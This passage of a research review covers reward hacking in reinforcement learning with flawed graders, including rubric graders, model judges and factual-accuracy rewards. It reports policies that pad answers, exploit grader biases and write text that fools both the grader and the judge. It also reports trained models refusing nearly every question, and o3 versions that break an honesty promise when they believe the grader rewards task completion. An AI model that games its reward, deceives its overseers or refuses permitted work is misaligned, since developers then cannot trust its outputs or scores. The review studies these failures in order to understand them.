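### A test with an exact score for explanations

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, ran a second controlled test on a task closer to grading a written answer. A set of rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, must explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can work out exactly which features matter. The true score combines precision (how many of the cited features matter) with recall (how many of the features that matter are cited), and deducts points for excessive length or for misstating the decision.

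The researchers trained the model for 150 steps with the exact score and with several flawed versions of it. The "sufficiency" grader checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. The model's true score was 0.731 before training.

| Grader that supplied the reward | True score after training | Features cited, start → end | Steps with no learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|
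| Exact (two runs) | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency (two runs) | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 75 |
| Decision only, ignoring the reasons | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 | 137 |
| One rule missing (two runs) | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 | 16, 4 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 | 4.7 → 3.8 | 0 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 0 |

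Under the sufficiency grader, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. If three features matter and an explanation cites those three plus five others, its precision is 0.375, its recall is 1 and its combined score is 0.55. The sufficiency grader still gives it full marks, because adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. On new cases, the grader rated the first of the two trained models at 0.940, while that model's true score had fallen to 0.667. The model's explanations did not use more words, so a length limit would not have caught the problem.

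The grader with a missing rule scored explanations far below their true value, but this did no harm because it mostly ranked them correctly and GRPO learns from the ranking. The decision-only grader almost immediately began giving every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. In a single run where a language model read the explanations, the final score was 0.865, level with the result from the exact grader.

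Arunkumar and colleagues argue that developers can predict such outcomes before training. They measured each grader's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. The sufficiency grader had a selection error of 0.208 and the noisiest grader 0.308, yet both caused similar losses. Across 13 runs, a given amount of misranking did about 2.3 times as much damage when the grader scored too generously, after adjusting for steps in which the model learned nothing.

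This does not necessarily contradict Egashira's finding that initial error rates do not predict the outcome, because the two studies measured different things. Selection error is measured on test explanations written to include padding and other likely faults, whereas an initial error rate is measured on whatever the untrained policy writes. Using selection error therefore depends on guessing what the policy might learn to do. Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted the numerical relationship after the original runs had finished, and it did not hold in a second implementation. In ten new runs, the sufficiency grader lowered the true score every time, but by 0.017 to 0.096 instead of the original 0.218.

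### From sums to facts

A policy learning arithmetic can earn more reward by actually getting better at arithmetic. In Egashira's experiment, the untrained Qwen model already gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 86.2% of the questions, although only 20.6% of single attempts were correct. Training with perfect grading raised the single-attempt figure to 85.6% but the 16-attempt figure only to 91.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from the model more reliably giving answers it could already produce.

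When a policy lacks a fact, it may not write any correct answers for training to reinforce. In the model of Rad and colleagues, answers that the policy never writes stay at zero probability, even with a perfect grader. If the policy writes the true year of Hanna Lorenz's medal, 1963, once in 1,000 answers, a group of eight answers includes it only 0.8% of the time. Learning that year would also do little to help the policy answer questions about other people, whereas learning a better method of addition helps with every sum.

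On such questions, grading errors can be all the policy learns from. Suppose it writes eight wrong answers, four confident and four qualified. A perfect grader rejects them all, so none has an advantage. A grader with the error rates in the two-style example accepts at least one of them 80% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴ × 0.95⁴), and is six times as likely to accept each confident answer as each qualified one. Whenever it accepts some answers and rejects others, training reinforces a falsehood, usually a confident one. A grader's weak preference for one style may therefore matter more for facts than the arithmetic results suggest. In arithmetic, the reward for learning to be right could outweigh a trigger that worked half the time, but when the policy can't become more accurate, no such reward outweighs a small preference between styles.

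False rejections may also do more harm in grading factual claims than in grading arithmetic. In three of the four arithmetic runs where the grader rejected correct answers over formatting, the models ended within half a point of the accuracy they reached with a perfect grader, but the experiment measured only accuracy. A model that avoids false rejections by dropping "probably" may also keep its accuracy, but readers are no longer warned that it was unsure.

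If the policy and the grader share a factual error, the reward on a question can be reversed. Suppose the policy's wrong answers are mostly 1958 and the grader marks that date correct. Then f and g are both close to 1, so J is close to −1 for this question, even if J is high on average. Gupta and Joshi describe a related experiment in mathematics by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, who replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of them lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across five benchmarks, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points. The result may not transfer directly to factual questions, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of their tasks were mathematical.

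## Experiments with model graders as the source of reward

In arithmetic experiments, researchers can deliberately add an error to the reward and measure the harm exactly. Open-ended questions, such as how to treat an illness, have no single answer that a program can check, so developers often use a language model to supply the reward. Researchers then don't know the grader's errors in advance and usually estimate the harm using other graders.

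### Rubric rewards

Many of these experiments use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one question. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met. Some criteria describe desired content and others describe faults, and the reward is

(weight of desired criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight.

Suppose a rubric for "Who was Hanna Lorenz?" gives 5 points for stating that she won the Keller Medal in 1963, 3 for stating that she grew up in Graz, and 2 for not inventing a publication. An answer that says she grew up in Graz, dates the medal to 1958 and invents no publication earns 5 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.5. If the grader gives the 5 points for the medal only because the answer mentions it, the reward rises to 1.

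The rubric can also have gaps. The policy loses no reward for a false statement that no criterion covers, even if the grader applies every criterion correctly.

### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions. The reward came from a grader they call weak (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and from one they call strong (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as reward.

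Every 25 training steps, the researchers compared the training grader's verdicts with those of the panel on 300 test questions per subject. They defined the exploitation rate as

Σ w N J / Σ w N,

where the sums run over all criteria and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and 0 otherwise. If the grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

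The table gives percentages. HealthBench is a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and another model, GPT-4.1, graded it.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9 | 92.1 |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8 | 92.1 |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39 → 65 | 15–21, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63 → 75 | 19–28, no upward trend |
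| HealthBench, start → peak → end | 21.4 → 29.3 → 27.7 | 21.4 → 31.9 → 31.6 |

In medicine, the exploitation rate for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A rising exploitation rate does not by itself mean that the policy is getting worse. Suppose that over 25 steps it newly meets 60 criteria and gets false credit for 40 more, a rate of 40%. If it later meets only 20 new ones and again gets false credit for 40, the rate is 67%, although the number of false credits hasn't changed. The panel's own scores show how much real progress remained. In medicine, the policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.360. So the weak grader taught the policy something useful, then stopped helping and did some harm, while its own scores kept rising. (Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning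 sign that needs no panel, the self-internalization gap.)

The panel is also an imperfect check on the strong training grader, because its members matched expert judgments only about as well as that grader did. The researchers compared graders with medical and science experts, using a score that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, the strong grader 80.1 and 80.2, and the weak grader 76.3 and 74.5. Some of the 15–21% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong grader may therefore be the panel's mistakes. Requiring all three members to reject a credit makes such mistakes less likely, but it also misses any false credit that even one member accepts.

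### Three recurring failures

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the panel rejected and had GPT-5.4 describe why the training grader was wrong. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. One criterion in the rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table uses invented answers to show how each type of failure could lead a grader to credit this criterion.

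| Failure | Share of cases | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." (omits the dilution) |
| Treats an unstated point as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy." (leaves the grader to supply the cause) |
| Matches the topic or a related idea | 29.4% | "Red cell mass rises more than plasma volume." (false) |

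The grading prompt already instructed the grader to reject a criterion if any part was missing, but the most common specific failure, at 32.9% of cases, was accepting a criterion when only one of two required parts was present. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, with nearly the same proportions of each error type.

Only the last of the three example answers is false. The other two are true but incomplete, so the exploitation rate doesn't measure how many falsehoods the grader accepts. A policy could raise the rate by mentioning many topics without making any false claims.

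### Why factual correctness fell under the strong grader

To measure quality more broadly, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, factual correctness fell by 0.85, from 4.85 to 4.00, while completeness rose by 1.07. On HealthBench questions, factual correctness fell by 0.42.

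The rubrics rewarded adding content much more than avoiding errors. About 90% of their weight went to the presence of facts, disclaimers or good style, and only 3.6% went to criteria that require the grader to check for incorrect statements. An answer with one false claim fails such a criterion just as an answer with five does, so errors after the first add no penalty. The original model met these criteria only 36% of the time, so it often had no such credit to lose. After training the figure was 39%, which did not show a decline in correctness. A reward that checks each claim separately would count later errors too.

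Correctness scores may have fallen because the answers got longer, rather than because each claim became less reliable. The trained model's answers were 2.8 times as long, and the panel's instructions tied the correctness score to the number of errors (a 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a 3 means three or four). If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims contains one error on average and an answer with 28 contains almost three. Across training checkpoints, answers that met more of the content criteria contained more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed. On HealthBench, answers became only 1.7 times as long, which fits the smaller fall in correctness. Readers still have more errors to deal with in the longer answers.

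Overall quality, judged without the rubric, fell less under the strong grader than under the weak one. In medicine it fell by 0.95 points with the strong grader and 2.26 with the weak one, and in science by 0.31 and 1.65.

### Cheap graders that train well

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They screened 52 models as graders, chose twelve, and trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on HealthBench. They also trained the largest policy on PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then scored the trained policies, and the researchers averaged their scores.

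The table shows percentages for the harder HealthBench questions. Agreement is the average share of criteria on which a training grader gave the same verdict as the three reference models.

| Training grader | Agreement | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 16 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85 | 34 | 26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81 | 28 | 21 |
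| Gemma 4 26B | 79 | 34 | 27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78 | 32 | no result |
| Qwen3 8B | 77 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65 | 29 | 19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52 | 21 | 3 |

Gemma 4 26B cost about a tenth as much as Grok 4.20 in the screening test and trained a slightly better policy. Across all three subjects, policies trained with it scored an average of 1.0 point below the best result for each comparison. The researchers also tried simply picking the cheapest grader with at least 80% agreement. The average gap from the best result was then 2.7 points, but it was 6.2 points on a mix of hard and ordinary HealthBench questions. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost an estimated $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT-OSS-20B.

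These gaps probably make the cheap graders look better than they are. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how the policies trained with it performed, so a developer who has to choose a grader before training might do worse. They also did not train any policy with Claude Opus 4.6 or the other two reference models, so their results don't show how much a policy would gain from the most expensive grading.

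Very weak graders harmed the policies trained with them. LFM2 24B agreed with the references about as often as a coin flip would, and the smallest policy trained with it ended up writing answers about one token long. But poor agreement does not explain every failure. Qwen3 8B agreed with the references about as often as Grok 4.20 did, yet every policy trained with Qwen3 8B ended below its starting score, and the researchers could not establish why. On the mixed HealthBench questions, the smallest policy ended below its starting score with 7 of the 11 graders that had results.

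Agreement was a limited guide to a grader's value in training. When the researchers excluded the Qwen3 8B grader, agreement accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores associated with the choice of grader. In a separate analysis of the largest policy, with that grader included, no measure of agreement accounted for more than about 10%.

A training grader can agree with the reference models and still be wrong. The three reference models gave a unanimous verdict on only 81.5% of the criteria in one sample, so at least one of them was wrong on each of the other 18.5%. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. The reference models could also share a bias, such as accepting answers that meet only part of a criterion. Because the same models were used to check the training grader and to score the policies,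 a grader with that bias would look accurate, and a policy that exploited it would score well.

### What the two studies jointly support

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because "cheap" and "weak" mean different things. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in Mahmoud's experiments, was one of Plesner's twelve candidates and cost about a twentieth as much as Claude Opus 4.6 under the same settings. Both studies found that an inexpensive open model can be a useful grader, but they differ more on which one to choose. On Plesner's financial tasks, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as grader scored 38, while those trained with six other graders scored 45 or 46. By the end of the GPT-OSS-120B run, 96% of the policy's answers exceeded the length limit, which may explain part of the gap.

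Plesner's runs were also much shorter, ending at step 99 on HealthBench and step 49 on the other tasks. In Mahmoud's medical runs, the policy trained with the weak grader scored 1.2 points below the one trained with the strong grader on HealthBench at step 100, and 3.9 points below it at step 450. The steps are roughly comparable because both studies used about 120 to 130 questions per step, although Mahmoud and colleagues sampled twice as many answers per question. If they had stopped at step 100, they too might have concluded that the weak grader was nearly good enough.

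In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. On hard HealthBench questions, the model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while its score from the training grader kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score for the model fell by about 22 points from its peak. In both subjects, the decline began after the point where Plesner's runs ended.

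A developer can reasonably use a cheap grader for a short run if a separate reference shows the policy improving, but the results don't show that it will remain adequate for a longer run. Nobody in these studies trained with a Gemma grader for 450 steps, so it might hold up as well as GPT-OSS-120B did or decline like GPT-4o-mini.

A high rubric score also doesn't establish that a policy has become more accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues found the decline by measuring factual correctness without the rubric, which Plesner and colleagues did not do. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the policies' answers also grew much longer, with the average on legal and financial tasks rising from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. They couldn't tell whether the extra text was useful. A cheap grader could match an expensive one on rubric scores even if both rewarded answers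 with more false claims.

### Graders that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a grader is harder to exploit if it writes out its reasoning first. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the correct judge and trained Qwen3 models to imitate its scores for general answer quality. Some of these graders gave a score directly, while others also learned to imitate the judge's reasoning. The researchers then used the graders to train policies for up to 1,200 steps.

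Every policy trained with a direct grader eventually earned high scores from that grader and falling scores from the judge. Larger graders delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With reasoning graders, the judge's scores kept rising. In the run the researchers examined most closely, the answers showed that the policy had learned to write text that misled both its grader and the judge, instead of answering better. The same text also misled GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark, where the 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons against a baseline.

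The result shows that a stronger judge can reveal exploitation only if the policy has not learned to fool that judge too. This risk is higher when the training grader has learned to reason like the judge. Mahmoud's panel is safer because it combines three developers' models, but Kohli found that models from different developers also share many errors. Mahmoud's runs also ended well before the point at which the judge's scores began to rise sharply in Liu's experiments, which was after 700 to 1,000 steps.

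The graders' accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not predict these outcomes. A 14-billion-parameter direct grader agreed with the judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader did (0.88 versus 0.86 on a chance-corrected scale), but the policies trained with it scored far lower with the judge. Another reasoning grader, not trained on the judge's written reasoning, reached 0.85, and its policies also declined.

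Models exploit rubric graders in similar ways. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a grader gave high scores to answers that claimed to be correct. When a grader regraded such answers and was told not to credit those claims, the rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The new instructions also required it to quote supporting text for each content criterion, so generally stricter grading may explain part of the drop. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produced comparable failures by planting known biases in a rubric grader.

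### Rules and models in mathematics

Grading errors are easier to measure in mathematics because most questions have a reference answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), rule-based programs that compare an answer with the reference almost never accepted a wrong one, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected more correct answers when grading stronger models, because those models solved harder problems whose answers can be written in many equivalent forms.

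Huang and colleagues then had a small language model review the answers the program rejected, to recover those that were correct. A policy trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the program alone and 41.0% before training. On general science questions, where the program recognized only 47% of correct answers, the combination gained 3.6 points.

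The researchers next fine-tuned the language model to grade more accurately. Among answers that the program had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. After about 450 steps of training with the improved grader, the policy began producing outputs with no meaningful answer, which the grader accepted. Its reward rose sharply while its real accuracy collapsed. The best checkpoint from this run scored 55.6%, barely above the program alone.

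In this study, graders that wrote out their reasoning were generally easier to mislead than two fine-tuned graders that returned a verdict directly. A policy trained with one of those two showed no sign of exploiting it. Liu's direct graders, by contrast, all failed. They scored open-ended quality from 0 to 9, while Huang's graders only had to decide whether a short answer matched a reference. This difference in task may matter more than whether the grader reasons first. Huang's results are probably more applicable to factual questions with reliable references.

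### Policies that learn what the grader wants

A policy can exploit a grader without representing it. It may also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader prefers and supplying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

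The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents to change those beliefs. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task and a developer that prefers honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. They then put each copy in a situation where it could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the late version's behavior depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewards. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose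 during training, though by different amounts.

Højmark and colleagues did not test factual answers, and they caution that their measurements apply only to the kinds of task they used. Still, reward-seeking would weaken a limit seen in the arithmetic experiments, where a policy could exploit a trigger only if it already produced that trigger by chance. A policy that predicts its grader will favour exact dates or confident wording could start using them for that reason, and could adjust its answers when a developer replaces the grader.

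## Rewards built to train factual accuracy

A policy trained on a rubric can score well while its answers contain more false claims, because few criteria deduct points for errors. Several groups have therefore built rewards based on checking an answer's facts directly. But a policy can raise such a reward by adding claims that are easy to get right, avoiding specifics or declining to answer.

### Precision, detail and relevance

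The simplest factual reward is precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that it favours short answers, because writing one correct claim is much easier than writing 50 without an error. If the reward also counts the number of supported claims, a model could score well by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. One of their early models did something similar when asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

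Their reward combines three terms. With S supported claims out of T in total, it is

S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW.

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. VeriScore supplies S and T. Its original version took about two minutes per answer, but the researchers cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

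They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights. The table gives averages over six long-answer benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
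| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

With the precision term alone, answers contained fewer claims in total but more supported ones. Adding 1 to the denominator may have discouraged very short answers, because one correct claim scores only 0.5 while 50 correct claims score 0.98. But the win rate fell, and it fell further with the detail term, as the model added general statements that were true but less relevant. The relevance term reversed this decline, so the main model uses it without the detail term. Its weight of only 0.1 can still matter because GRPO compares answers to the same question, and their precision may differ by less than 0.1.

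Other models graded the answers in training and evaluation, but both rounds of grading used VeriScore's method, which credits a supported claim regardless of its subject. The win rate is therefore the only check on relevance, and no people checked the answers.

### Padding still pays

Suppose an answer has 6 supported claims out of 10. The first term is 6/11, or 0.55. Adding 10 true but irrelevant claims raises it to 16/21, or 0.76. If the original answer earns the 0.1 for relevance and the padded one doesn't, the total still rises from 0.65 to 0.76. Four such claims are enough to make up for the lost 0.1.

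As with plain precision, adding a claim raises the score on average if the claim's chance of being accepted is higher than the current score, here 55%. A textbook fact about immigration law will almost always be accepted, while a specific claim about a little-known lawyer might be accepted half the time. Adding the textbook fact is therefore better for the score, even though the reader learns nothing about the lawyer from it.

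*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model trained with a reward that merges claims that repeat one another and weights the rest by importance, so restating one easy fact doesn't raise the score. The weight is based on comparing each claim with the sentences of the response, so it does not by itself exclude facts about the wrong subject.

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a customer-support agent trained on a score that combined precision and coverage nearly stopped consulting its knowledge base. The researchers added a bonus of 0.2pq, where p is the answer's precision and q is the share of the relevant sections that the agent retrieved. Multiplying by p reduces the bonus when the agent retrieves the relevant sections but then writes unsupported claims. The bonus increased retrieval and slightly reduced hallucinations, but doubling its weight raised the hallucination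 rate to 30.7%.

### One contradiction, no reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a reward with no partial credit, called binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). For each training question, they search Google using the dataset's stored response and save up to ten pages. When the policy writes an answer, a keyword search picks eight passages from those pages, and a Qwen3-32B grader compares them with the whole answer. The reward is 0 if the grader finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Because the method skips claim extraction, it processes answers two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward.

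Under this rule, padding an answer with a safe but irrelevant claim leaves its expected reward unchanged, and adding a risky claim lowers it. If each of an answer's n claims has an independent chance q of producing a contradiction, the expected reward is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 5%, an answer with 14 claims passes 49% of the time, and one with 30 passes 21%.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, in percent. For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that the evidence doesn't support. For short answers, it is the share of questions the model answers wrongly when it is allowed to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness by having a model compare answers.

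| Reward | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| General quality, rated 0 to 10 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate. When the researchers corrected the factual error in one response, the general grader's score rose by only 0.1. Binary RAR's lead over VeriScore is small on long answers but large on short ones and on AlpacaEval. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the researchers stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps, about half the usual length, to keep the model's general abilities from declining.

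In biographies, Binary RAR cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). Almost all of the net reduction therefore came from claims the evaluation counted as wrong.

### Why the policy keeps answering

On short questions, the trained model declined to answer far more often. The table lists percentages, some of them calculated from the published rates, for PopQA and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

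| | PopQA, before → after | GPQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4 → 18.0 | 48.8 → 44.2 |
| Wrong | 71.2 → 26.8 | 50.0 → 28.3 |
| Abstained | 8.4 → 55.2 | 1.2 → 27.5 |

When the researchers made the model answer every question, it was slightly more accurate on both sets than before training, so it had not lost its knowledge.

It is less obvious why the model kept answering at all. "I don't know" contradicts nothing and always earns 1, so with an accurate grader the break-even point for answering is complete certainty. What holds the policy back is the KL penalty, which subtracts β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. If training fully optimized the reward minus this penalty, the probability of each answer y would be proportional to

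P₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where P₀ is the starting model's probability and r is the reward. When β is 0.001, an answer with reward 1 gains a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ over one with reward 0. Wrong answers all but disappear, and the accepted answers keep their original proportions.

Suppose the starting model gives the right year for Hanna Lorenz's medal 20% of the time, a wrong year 72% of the time and "I don't know" 8% of the time. The optimized policy would give the right year 71% of the time and abstain 29% of the time. If the starting model had given the right year only 1% of the time and still abstained 8% of the time, the optimized policy would abstain 89% of the time. Abstention would be most common on questions that the starting model rarely got right. But if the starting model never abstained, training would have no abstentions to reinforce.

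Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and the size of β affects the result. In one comparison, a β of 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers and a lower AlpacaEval score, while 0.003 prevented this. The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 and kept its AlpacaEval score, so the right value probably depends on the model.

Rewarding a model for refusing to answer can easily make it refuse too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing led a search agent to refuse 99.9% of the time when training began without prior examples. When training began with examples, larger rewards for refusing made the answers the agent attempted more accurate, but it gave far fewer correct answers overall.

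### Ratings and all-or-nothing verdicts

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried three rewards between VeriScore and Binary RAR. When the same grader rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10, the policy learned to write in styles that the grader scored highly. When the reward was the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, the policy added true but less relevant statements. A pass-or-fail version of VeriScore, with a threshold of 0.5, was also sensitive to style and reduced general quality.

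GRPO makes ratings easier to exploit because it magnifies small differences. Suppose four answers contain no errors, but the grader gives two of them 9 because they have headings and gives the other two 8. The mean is 8.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the answers with headings get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. A yes-or-no grader would give all four the same reward, and training would reinforce none of them.

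All-or-nothing rewards protect only against grader biases too weak to change a verdict. Egashira and colleagues used such rewards in their arithmetic experiments, and the grader that accepted any answer containing "python" still ruined the policy.

All-or-nothing rewards also lose much of the training signal on hard questions. An answer with one error gets the same reward as an answer with ten. If only 2% of a policy's answers pass, a group of eight contains no accepted answer 85% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from that group. *SEVA* (2026) describes this problem in training a model to check whether sources support claims, and solves it by giving partial credit for the reasoning. For long factual answers, however, partial credit again allows the policy to exploit small differences between scores.

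### What a contradiction check misses

The table compares VeriScore's S/(T + 1) with Binary RAR on invented answers about Lorenz, assuming that the grader makes no mistakes and that the only document about her is the encyclopedia article, which gives her home town and the year of the medal.

| Answer | S/(T + 1) | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|
| From Graz, won the medal in 1963 | 0.67 | 1 |
| From Graz, won the medal in 1958 | 0.33 | 0 |
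| From Graz, won the medal (no year) | 0.67 | 1 |
| The first answer plus five true facts about plants | 0.88 | 1 |
| The first answer plus the true claim about the cello | 0.50 | 1 |
| The first answer plus an invented chess title | 0.50 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 |

VeriScore penalizes the true claim about the cello because the article doesn't mention it. Binary RAR avoids that false rejection because its prompt instructs the grader to pass any information the documents don't contradict, but this also lets the invented chess title through. The prompt also instructs the grader not to count omissions as errors, so a policy that is uncertain about the year can earn the full reward by leaving it out.

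Missing evidence may be common. In the check by Song and colleagues, search results left 42% of claims unsettled, and a grader that looks only for contradictions would pass all of them. The saved pages may add to the problem because the search that found them used the dataset's response. If the policy writes about a different side of the subject, those pages are less likely to expose its errors.

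This leniency does not fully explain the reported gains. The evaluation counted unsupported claims as wrong, so a policy that had learned to invent uncheckable claims would have scored poorly. The evaluation was less effective at catching vagueness, because "won the medal" and "won the medal in 1963" each counted as one correct claim.

Errors that the verifier misses can persist in the trained model. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that once training had reinforced a false claim, later versions of the model generally kept recalling it at about the same rate. In multiple-choice tests, the models also became less likely to choose "None of the above" over the false claim. A made-up claim that the documents don't contradict could therefore make a policy less likely to abstain on the same question later.

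### Five methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues tested whether training of this kind works outside its developers' set-ups. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods, including the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. FLAME trains the model on pairs of answers ranked by precision, and FactAlign trains it on answers that score above its own average. KnowRL's reward includes 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. FAITH adds an estimate of what the model knows to the prompt and rewards short answers accordingly.

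The table shows results on biographies and on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions about common misconceptions.

| Method | Claims per biography | Precision (%) | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.6 | 35.1 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 17.0 |

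None of the methods was clearly better than the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision only because its biographies averaged three words. FactGRPO had a small but statistically significant gain in F1@K on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed, but this gain disappeared when K rose from 20 to 23.

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards reinforce length, format or brevity instead of accuracy. In KnowRL, for example, a model that answers correctly with probability p has an expected reward of 3p − 1 from the correctness term, so refusing gives a higher reward whenever p is below two thirds. Four of their first KnowRL runs ended with refusal rates of 97% to 100%. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning at a lower learning rate kept refusals near 0.2%.

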